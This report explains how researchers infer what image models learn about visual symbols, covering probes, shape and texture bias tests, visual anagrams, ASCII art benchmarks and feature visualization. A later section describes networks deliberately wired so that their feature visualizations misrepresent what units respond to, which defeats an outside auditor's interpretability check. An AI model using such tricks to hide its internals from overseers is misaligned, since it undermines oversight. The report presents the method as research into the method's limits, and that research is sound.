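# What Image Models Learn about Visual Symbols, and How It Is Inferred from Their Activations and Outputs

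## What it means to say that an image model has learned a symbol

Image models are neural networks that take pictures as input, produce them as output, or do both. Developers train them on very large collections of images, which contain many marks that people made to mean something, such as letters, logos, arrows, road signs, hearts and watermarks. Developers usually don't give the model a list of these marks or explain what they mean. Researchers have to infer what a model has learned about the marks from the numbers it computes internally or from its outputs.

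Take a red heart. Someone who says that a model "knows the heart symbol" could be making any of five claims:

- The model tells hearts from other shapes.
- "Heart" can be read from the model's activations, which are the numbers its units compute for a given image.
- The model uses that information when it produces its output.
- The model can draw hearts.
- The model links hearts with something else, such as love.

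These claims need different evidence, and each can be true even if the next is false. Before discussing the cases, it helps to define what a symbol is and what kind of model is supposed to have learned it.

### Symbol, shape and motif

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted signs by how they are connected to what they stand for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Peirce's Theory of Signs*). An icon shares a quality with its object, as a portrait does with its sitter. An index has a physical or causal connection to its object, as smoke does to fire or a weathercock does to the wind. A symbol stands for its object by convention, as words do. Peirce came to think that a single sign can mix all three. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a white dove. The drawing resembles a bird, its appearance at a peace rally connects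 it to a real event, and people read it as peace because they have learned to.

The red heart is mostly a symbol in this sense. It looks only a little like the organ, and its shape could have come to mean something other than love. But the heart under a social media post is also an index, since it shows that somebody pressed a button.

A shape is an outline, whether or not it means anything. A heart-shaped leaf, for example, has the shape but symbolizes nothing. A motif is a visual element that recurs across many images, such as a sunset over water, and it may or may not stand for anything. An experiment can therefore show that a network responds to the heart shape, or that hearts are a motif in a generator's pictures, without showing that either model connects hearts with love.

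Peirce also held that only some of a sign's features carry its meaning. In a paint chip, for example, only the color matters. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) points out that human readers treat a written word's font, size and position as largely incidental, whereas a picture's texture, shading and background may all carry meaning. An image model receives both words and pictures as pixels, and has to learn which properties matter for which marks.

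### What all the A's have in common

The best-known argument against the idea that learning a symbol means storing a template of it comes from Hofstadter's *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982), a reply to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth had built Metafont, a program that draws letters from adjustable parameters. In one demonstration, he typeset a psalm while gradually changing 28 parameters, so that the letters shifted from an old-fashioned typeface to a modern one. Hofstadter asked whether any finite set of parameters could produce every possible letter A and nothing else.

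A program can meet either half of that condition without meeting the other. One that prints every combination of black and white pixels will eventually print every A, but it will also print K's and pictures of frogs. If a program has only a few adjustable settings for one typeface, it will print only A's but miss most of them. Hofstadter displayed 56 capital A's from commercial typefaces and went through the usual suggestions for what they share. The A of a typeface called Stop seems to be neither open at the bottom nor closed at the top, contrary to one suggestion that every A is both. Some A's have no crossbar, and others have several.

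Hofstadter's alternative was that a letter consists of roles, such as "crossbar". A stroke gets a score on several tests, none of which it has to pass, and it fills the role if the score is above some threshold. Two strokes can share a role, or one stroke can fill two. Hofstadter also compared the category of A's to the mathematical truths that, by Gödel's theorem, no single consistent formal system can capture in full. He said this was a metaphor and could not be proved, and the argument about templates does not depend on it.

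Zender (2026), in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, an editorial for the reprint of Hofstadter's article, recalls that the type designer Adrian Frutiger did find a common core. Frutiger overlaid widely used typefaces and found a "basic skeleton" where they overlapped. This works for the typefaces people read most, but those are much more alike than Hofstadter's examples.

*Total Disentanglement of Font Images into Style and Character Class Features* (2024) describes a network that splits a picture of a letter into a style vector and a content vector. The content vector is almost the same for A's in different fonts, but it produces a visible A only when combined with a style vector. This shows that many A's can share an internal code without sharing a template. It does not show that the code covers A's nobody has drawn yet, which was Hofstadter's point.

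The heart has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can be printed on a playing card, formed by two people with their hands, or typed as "<3", which lies on its side with a gap in the middle. Passing a test that uses only upright red hearts is weak evidence that a model recognizes the other forms.

One more ambiguity is worth clearing up, because "symbol" has a second meaning in this literature. Some methods convert a network's continuous internal vectors into a small set of discrete codes and call the codes symbols. In Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, each vector $z$ from a video model gets the number of the nearest entry in a learned codebook $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

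$$s = \arg\min_k \lVert z - e_k \rVert$$

Here, code number 5 is a label for a region of the model's internal space. As Liu notes, it has no intrinsic meaning, and someone has to find out which inputs the model maps to it. A model could have a code that activates for hearts, or it could have no discrete codes and still handle hearts well. Throughout this report, "visual symbol" means the mark in the picture.

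### Four kinds of model

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. If "heart" is on the list, the classifier has learned from labeled examples to give images of hearts a high score in that category.

CLIP is a family of models with two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pushes the vectors for an image and its caption to point in similar directions, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture as a heart or a spade, one compares its vector with the vectors for "a heart" and "a spade" and chooses the closer one.

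A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt that a separate text encoder has turned into vectors. It learns to do this by training to predict the noise added to pictures.

A vision-language model, or VLM, is a language model that also accepts images. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) lists the usual three parts: an image encoder, a light connector that projects the encoder's output into a space the language model can use, and the language model, which generates the answer. Some recent systems, called unified models, both answer questions about images and generate them.

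In all of these, the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each image. The activations of one layer form a vector, and people loosely call the space of such vectors a latent space. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) illustrates the strict sense with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. If the network compresses each image to three numbers, each image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Nearby points produce similar images, and moving in some direction may turn a black-and-white image into a colored one.

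This picture fits older generators better than diffusion models. Schaerf generated two images in parallel and, one layer at a time, inserted the second image's activations into the generation of the first. Some layers carried over the composition, others the content, and others the colors and surface detail, and the positions of these layers differed between models. The space of text prompts is not arranged by visual similarity either, since a point between a prompt for a dog and one for an astronomer on a horse produced the interior of a room. A diffusion model may therefore not store the heart symbol in one place, and a search of one layer can miss most of it.

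### Three sources of evidence

The first method is to read the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. For an activation vector $h$, a heart probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and classifies the image as a heart when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. Researchers then test it on images it was not trained on. The choice of images matters because, if every heart in the set is red and every other shape is blue, a probe that classifies every image correctly may be detecting color rather than shape.

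Researchers can also intervene on the model and observe how its output changes. Ablation switches off part of the network, for instance by setting some activations to zero. Feature steering adds a direction $v$ that is claimed to correspond to a property, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and increases the strength $\alpha$. Activation patching copies activations from the model's run on one image into its run on another. Interventions give better evidence than probes that the model uses a property, but ablation can break things unrelated to hearts, and a large enough push along $v$ can produce hearts even if the model rarely relies on that direction without steering.

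Finally, researchers can study what a model answers, what it draws, and how these outputs change when the input changes. Outputs are often the only evidence outsiders have about commercial models whose internals are closed. They show what a model does but don't establish how it does it.

### Where the five claims come apart

In a classifier's last layer, telling hearts from other symbols is nearly the same as having "heart" readable from the activations, because each category's score is usually a weighted sum of them. In earlier layers, the two can differ. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. This kind of network keeps one vector for each patch of the image, plus the CLS token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. The model counted perfectly, but probes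 on the early layers found little trace of the count. At that stage the count was presumably spread over many vectors, and each probe was given only one.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models do much worse at matching visual entities that have no familiar name, even when their internal representations retain the detail needed for the task. A heart is therefore a more favorable case than an obscure maker's mark, because it has a familiar name.

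Huang and Chang's experiment is most useful for distinguishing information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying a single object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from one to two.

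Part of this follows from the design. A standard vision transformer takes its answer from the CLS token alone, so by the very end the other patches cannot affect the output. The study is also small, with one trained network, synthetic images and 20 pairs of images for the patching. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the inference from "readable" to "used", and one is enough to show that the inference is invalid. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives another, from language models. It split activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned components. Changing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behavior. A smaller set of features affected both.

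Drawing a symbol takes more than recognizing it. A classifier can use information about hearts but cannot draw one, because it has no means of producing a picture. Hofstadter's roles suggest that drawing also requires more knowledge, since knowing that a stroke passes as a crossbar does not tell anyone exactly what the stroke looks like. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, tested nine unified models in both directions and found that the gap persists. One likely reason is that many unified models use a CLIP-type encoder for understanding images and a different kind of encoder for generating them (*What Generation Knows*, 2026), so what one pathway has learned about hearts need not be available to the other.

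A model can also draw hearts without associating them with anything. For example, a diffusion model trained only on uncaptioned images of playing cards could produce flawless hearts, but nothing in its training would connect them with love. Real models show a milder version of this. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that unified models can accurately draw concepts they cannot describe in words, both in leading commercial systems and in controlled experiments.

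The link with love is the hardest of the five to establish, because a model's account of what a symbol means and the symbol's effect on the model have to be measured separately. *A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the two in VLMs given a programming task, where a red heart could change the kind of code the models wrote. A model that answers "love" when asked about a heart has shown that it can state the convention, but its answer doesn't establish how the heart affects the rest of its output.

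## Whether a model recognises a shape as a whole or by its parts and surface

A model that tells hearts from other shapes may be using the whole outline, just the pointed bottom, or only the color. Any of these cues works on an ordinary picture of a heart, so researchers can't tell from accuracy on ordinary pictures which one the model uses. They therefore make unusual pictures in which the cues disagree or one is missing. Most of these pictures show animals and objects rather than symbols, but the same question applies to any shape a model is supposed to have learned.

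### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) process an image by sliding small filters over it, then sliding more filters over the results. Many researchers assumed that these networks combine edges into parts, and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this against the idea that CNNs rely mostly on surface texture, such as fur or skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. For that picture, the top answer from ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on the ImageNet photo collection, was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

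The full set had 1,280 images from 16 categories. The researchers left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They also used only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly before mixing. Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons.

The standard score from this test is the shape bias. If $S$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $T$ the number that match the texture, then

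$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it ignores answers that match neither. If a network gets 100 images and gives 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 20 that match neither, its shape bias is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. A network with 3 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 92 that match neither would also get 37.5%, even though it recognizes almost nothing. The score can also rise without the network recognizing any more shapes. If a change to the first network turned 40 of its texture answers into answers that match neither, its shape bias would rise to 30/40, or 75%.

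Geirhos and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Among those answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and click on the texture.

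The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photo had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias was 81%, up from 22% after training on the ordinary photos. So the architecture did not force the preference for texture, which came largely from the training photos. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photos. That fell to 10% when the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted photos. Classifying the ordinary photos evidently didn't require much knowledge of whole shapes, which may explain why networks trained on them preferred texture.

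These are results about the networks of 2018, and later work has changed both the numbers and what people take them to mean.

### Generators used as classifiers

A text-to-image generator doesn't return a category, but Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, found a way to get one out of it. They add noise to the test image and have the model remove it once for each candidate category, with a prompt that names the category. The prompt that gives the closest reconstruction wins:

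$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y_k, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the test image, $x_t$ is the same image with noise added at level $t$, and $\tilde{x}_\theta$ is the model's reconstruction given the prompt for category $y_k$. The average runs over many random draws of the noise $\epsilon$ and the level $t$, and the weight $w_t$ makes lightly noised versions count more.

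Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested image generators as classifiers on the cue-conflict images. The diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion had shape biases of 99% and 93%. Parti, which generates an image one piece at a time, had a shape bias of 92%. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

One explanation is that noise hides fine detail first, so a model that learns to remove noise has to rely on the larger structure. In a test of this idea, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photos with diffusion-style noise had a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The noise-trained network's shape bias rose to 78% when the test images had noise as well. This last setup had the most human-like shape bias of the three but the lowest accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images, at 43% compared with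 56% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Noise can't be the whole explanation either, since Parti doesn't use diffusion. The models also had different training data and text encoders, and Imagen received its images at 64 by 64 pixels, which removes a lot of texture. All three generators did considerably worse than people on rotated images, so a model with a near-perfect shape bias might still fail to recognize the sideways heart in "<3".

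### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the images used in the cue-conflict test. Style transfer brings along color and bits of outline as well as texture. It also covers the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have pushed them toward shape. The test's logic is also flawed, because the cue that decides a network's answer when two cues conflict need not be the one it depends on when they agree.

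Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. They altered 800 photos from the same 16 categories in four ways. Cutting a photo into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. A smoothing filter that mostly spares edges reduces texture, and converting to grayscale removes color. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives Burgert and colleagues' figures for accuracy on the altered photos as a share of accuracy on the originals.

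| | Outline broken | Local shape broken | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training performs fairly well when images have less texture but badly when their local shapes are removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They also find that better training can greatly reduce this reliance without changing the architecture, and that CLIP's results are closest to people's.

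The columns are hard to compare directly because the alterations aren't equally strong. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore arise because texture was altered less. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network.

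Part of the disagreement with the 2018 result is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a photo of many bottles side by side as "bottle texture", though every bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of that local shape. By either definition, the older CNNs relied heavily on small-scale detail.

This test doesn't establish how well any of these models uses the whole shape. People lose almost no accuracy when the outline is broken into nine pieces, presumably because one large piece is often enough. For example, they can still identify a dog from its head when the head is in the wrong corner.

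### The same pieces in a different order

Many symbols are distinguished by how their parts are arranged. The letters "b" and "d" have the same stem and bowl, and differ only in which side the bowl is on. A good test of whether a network registers arrangement would keep all the parts and change only their positions.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise shapes as wholes, using pictures made of 16 squares that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A diffusion model generates each picture in steps. At each step, it predicts the noise in the current order for one animal and in the shuffled order for the other. The program then unshuffles the second prediction and adds it to the first, so the image gradually comes to show one animal in each order.

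The test has 72 pairs covering nine animals, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With $f$ for the network, $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ for the two pictures in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ for the right answers, the score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \;\text{and}\; f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)} \,\right]$$

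CSS stands for configural shape score. Random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Unlike the shape bias, this score doesn't go up just because a network gets worse at texture.

Scores varied widely across the 86 models, and the best approached the human score. ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 17, while SigLIP, a CLIP-type model with a transformer of the same size, got 56. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet photos (76% and 75%), so that accuracy did not reflect the difference in their scores on the pairs.

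Doshi and colleagues checked whether a network could solve the puzzles from the seams where squares meet, without recognising the whole. They tested three networks that can only use small patches. The best got 4 pairs right, which makes the seams an unlikely explanation.

Training on repainted photos, which had greatly raised the shape bias in 2018, raised this score little or not at all. A good part of the earlier improvement seems to have come from making networks worse at recognising texture, as in the example where the bias rose to 75%. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the background texture from cue-conflict images was enough to raise the shape bias across their models. This supports the objection about backgrounds, since the shapes hadn't changed.

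The anagrams are also an imperfect test, because they are all paintings of animals in one style, and a network that registers arrangement may still fail if it isn't used to that style. The gap between the two transformers also isn't purely a matter of training, because one chose its answers through trained category scores and SigLIP chose by comparing images with text. Still, the gap is large, at 39 pairs out of 72, and either the style or the answering method would need to have a strong effect to account for it.

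### Pictures built from characters

In ASCII art, the parts of a picture are themselves symbols. A dog might be made of brackets, slashes and apostrophes, and to recognise it, a model has to use the shape they form together rather than the identity of each character. A photograph with a word written across it poses a similar problem, because a model can respond to either the word or the object shown. ASCII art is also useful because researchers can give a model the same picture as an image or as text.

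*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,526 drawings by human artists, in which models must pick the subject of each drawing from four options. Annotators removed any words that might give the answer away. Three people scored 100%, 98% and 97% on samples of 100 drawings. With images as input, GPT-5, included in a later version of the benchmark, scored 87.8%, and the best open-weight model scored 67.8%.

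Oddly, newer open models often did worse than older ones. Jia and colleagues suspect that developers had trained them so hard to read text in images that they now read the characters and miss the picture. Among open models, higher scores on text-reading benchmarks did go with lower scores on ASCII art. But models differ in many ways, so they also tried an intervention, which was to lower the resolution until the characters blurred. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 34.8% to 52.3%. (The paper gives exactly the same 52.3% for an older Qwen model, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Accuracy rose at each lower resolution they tried, though, which makes the trend itself believable.)

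So the model could recognize many drawings that it got wrong at its default setting, and its 34.8% accuracy there understated its ability. Further training suggests that the problem was in the image encoder. Adapting only the encoder on about 12,000 other drawings raised the accuracy to 75.5%, while adapting only the language part left it at 36.0%. The training may have taught the encoder something new, though, so this result doesn't prove that it already had the right information.

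In *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,315 drawings, GPT-5-mini averaged 84% across classes when given the drawings as images and 62% when given them as text. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82% and 80%. The drawings come from a public website, so GPT-4o may have seen the same strings in training, together with their titles. Its text score is therefore weak evidence that it reconstructs the two-dimensional picture from the characters. Jia and colleagues found that models working from text did better on small drawings, where a short run of characters can identify the subject, and had more trouble with large ones. That fits recognition by distinctive fragments at least as well as recognition of the whole. Features inside a model that respond to faces in ASCII drawings, covered in a later section, are more direct evidence.

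Luo and colleagues also tested whether CLIP gives similar vectors to drawings of the same thing, using drawings generated by language models. They measured how often two drawings from one class were more similar than two from different classes. The result was about 0.55, where chance is 0.5, and it rose to 0.83 when they kept only classes whose drawings had high average similarity. The higher figure is weak evidence about CLIP, because they used CLIP's own similarities to choose those classes. The paper attributes the low score to bad drawings in one place and to CLIP in another, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Applying the same measure to drawings by people would have been a better test of CLIP.

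### From scores to the code inside

The two pictures in an anagram pair differ only in how their parts are arranged, so if a network names both correctly, its output must depend on information about the arrangement. Its answers don't show what form that information takes, and a wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one.

Jaini and colleagues report that CLIP has a shape bias of 80% when it compares each image with one text prompt per category, and 57% when it uses a set of 80 prompts. The images were the same, and changing the prompts doesn't change the vectors that the image encoder produces, so the whole difference came from the text that CLIP compared those vectors with. The shape bias therefore depends on both the encoder and the prompts, and 57% can't be read as a property of the image representation alone.

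Doshi and colleagues then intervened on DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned from images without labels and solved 44 of the 72 anagram pairs. They restricted attention, the mechanism through which image patches exchange information, in one layer at a time. The score collapsed when each patch could draw only on neighbors one or two patches away, especially in the middle layers, but changed little when each patch could draw only on more distant ones. The transformer that had solved 17 pairs depended less on connections between distant patches.

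They also compared activations layer by layer in another high-scoring model. In early layers, two pictures made of the same squares had the most similar vectors. By the last layers, two pictures of the same animal had the most similar vectors, and sharing squares no longer made a difference. In ResNet-50, sharing squares affected similarity more than showing the same animal throughout the network.

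Written words allow the same kind of study with real symbols, since words such as "form" and "from" contain the same letters in a different order. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Word Recognition in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) retrained image-classifying CNNs to recognize written words, then examined the units that had specialized in words. These units responded to particular letters at particular positions, counted from the left or right end of the word, even when the word moved within the image. Units in earlier layers made this possible by responding to a letter at a certain distance from the blank space beside the word.

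Networks that learn from general image collections may handle words differently. Accuracy scores could not have revealed this code, because a network that stored every word as a separate template could tell "form" from "from" just as well.

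## Pictures computed to excite one part of a network

Agrawal and Dehaene could work out what their word units responded to because they knew to vary the letters and their positions. In a network trained on general photographs, a neuron might respond to hearts, to red, to the pointed bottom of any shape, or to something nobody has a name for. Feature visualization lets researchers find candidates without guessing them first. They compute a picture that raises the neuron's activation as far as possible, then look at it.

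### From noise to a picture

A researcher picks a neuron and gives the network an image of random noise. For every pixel, calculus gives the amount by which the neuron's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers form the gradient. A program changes each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each step is

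$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_n)$$

For a neuron that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the same list of weights at every step, so the noise gradually turns into a picture of the weights. The gradient for a neuron deep in a network depends on the current picture, so the result can depend on the starting noise.

Without further constraints, this doesn't work well. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual result as an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless excite the neuron strongly. They attribute part of the problem to the steps at which a network shrinks its internal image, since these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$, called a regularizer, and look for

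$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\right]$$

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \right)$$

Static has large differences almost everywhere and gets a large penalty. A plain red heart on a white background has differences only along its outline. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. If $\lambda$ is too high, real edges disappear along with the static.

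Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions no longer excite the chosen part of the network. One can also search only among images that a trained generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but as Olah and colleagues point out, it may then be unclear which features came from the network under study and which from the generator.

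The core idea dates from a 2009 paper by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who used hardly any regularization. In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google introduced DeepDream, which raises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer instead of the activation of one neuron. Squaring gives the strongest activations the most weight, so whatever the layer already responds to in a picture becomes more pronounced. A 2017 article then showed pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. Google Research's short announcement of the article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

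Researchers can also compute a picture for a whole category, such as "heart", by raising either the category's score or the probability that the network calculates from the scores of all the categories. The probability of "heart" goes up if the scores of all the other categories go down, even if nothing in the picture looks more like a heart. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by raising the score instead.

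### Real images that excite the same neuron

The simplest alternative is to run many real images through the network and keep the ones that excite the neuron most, which researchers call dataset examples. These look natural, but like the images used to train a probe, they can make it hard to tell whether a neuron responds to color or shape. If every heart in the collection is red, the top images for a neuron that responds to red may all be hearts. A computed picture could show a red blotch with no particular shape, which would suggest that color is enough. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimization is that it can separate the features that excite a neuron from those that merely occur alongside them.

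A computed picture can also mislead because it usually shows only one of the things that excite the neuron. In one of their examples, the picture contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then computed several pictures at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture became the better guess. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur.

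Another neuron's pictures showed cats and foxes but also cars, which makes it polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The optimization term that rewards differences between pictures can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes. Dataset examples help check for this. They also show what excites a neuron moderately, whereas optimization usually produces only extreme examples.

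### Networks built to fool the method

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a picture made this way doesn't have to reflect how a neuron responds to ordinary images. They built networks in which the two are unrelated.

They started with two units in the last layer of Inception-V1, one for feathers ($F$) and one for donuts ($D$). They also trained a small classifier, $E$, to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the visualization process. They then wired these into a new unit, $A$, which in effect computes

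$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $k$ is a large constant. For a photo, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualization, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photos, but visualizing it produces a picture of a donut.

The classifier's task is easy because visualizations start as static and never come to look much like photos, and it was right 99.49% of the time. The researchers copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, which shuffled the visualizations among the categories but lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet photos only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa by slightly changing the circuit.

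The other method Geirhos and colleagues used needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized pictures usually drive a unit far above the activations it reaches on natural images. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added components that stay at zero for natural images and switch on only at those much higher levels. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

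This kind of sabotage requires access to the network, and the researchers concede that it may rarely be plausible. It is a problem for an outside auditor who must rely on visualizations of someone else's model. Most other people who use these visualizations need to know whether anything similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with.

### A test on an ordinary network

The same researchers tested an unmodified Inception-V1, using the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. They picked ten categories at random and computed ten visualizations for each. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should also activate the earlier layers in the way cat photos do.

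For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They then put the result on a scale set by two comparisons between photos:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a visualization and photos of its category, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photos of the same category, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photos of different categories. A visualization of a cat would score 1 if the network processed it just like another cat photo, and 0 if it was no more similar to a cat photo than a photo of an airplane was.

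The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covered one network, one way of making visualizations, and only units in the last layer. Low scores in the earliest layers are also not very surprising, because those layers respond to edges and colors, which can look quite different in a computed picture even when it depicts a cat accurately. Low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss. Olah and his coauthors had described middle layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good visualization of a cat should include some of a cat's parts.

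A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar kind of picture would fail the test, so the researchers measured how similar same-category photos were in two other collections, one of which contains none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, these photos were still more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photos. The researchers acknowledge that the visualizations may be much stranger than either collection. I don't think this would do much to defend the method, because a picture too strange for the network to process normally is a poor guide to how it processes photos.

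### What the maximum leaves open

To examine whether a better visualization method would solve the problem, Geirhos and colleagues consider a perfect one, which returns the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the activation for another image.

There is a trivial strategy, which is always to guess the value halfway between the lowest and the highest. This can never be wrong by more than half the range. Their theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualizations can guarantee anything better. Write $\Phi(f)$ for the visualizations of a unit $f$, and $D$ for any rule that turns visualizations into predictions. Then for every $f$ there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualizations for which

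$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

An example with two pixels shows why. Suppose each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare these two units:

$$f_1 = 0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 \qquad\quad f_2 = 0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colors are swapped, so their visualizations are identical. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The visualizations don't show that the first unit depends mostly on the left pixel and the second mostly on the right one.

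Of the function types in the paper's overview, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow the activation to be predicted exactly. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, and the limit on its rate of change is known, one can sometimes tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This is a worst-case result in two ways. It shows that misleading units exist, without showing that training tends to produce them. It also measures the error on the single worst image, which might be static that no one would ever give the network. The researchers leave open how often training produces such units, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions rather than strange ones that a network would be unlikely to learn.

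### How much the pictures are still worth

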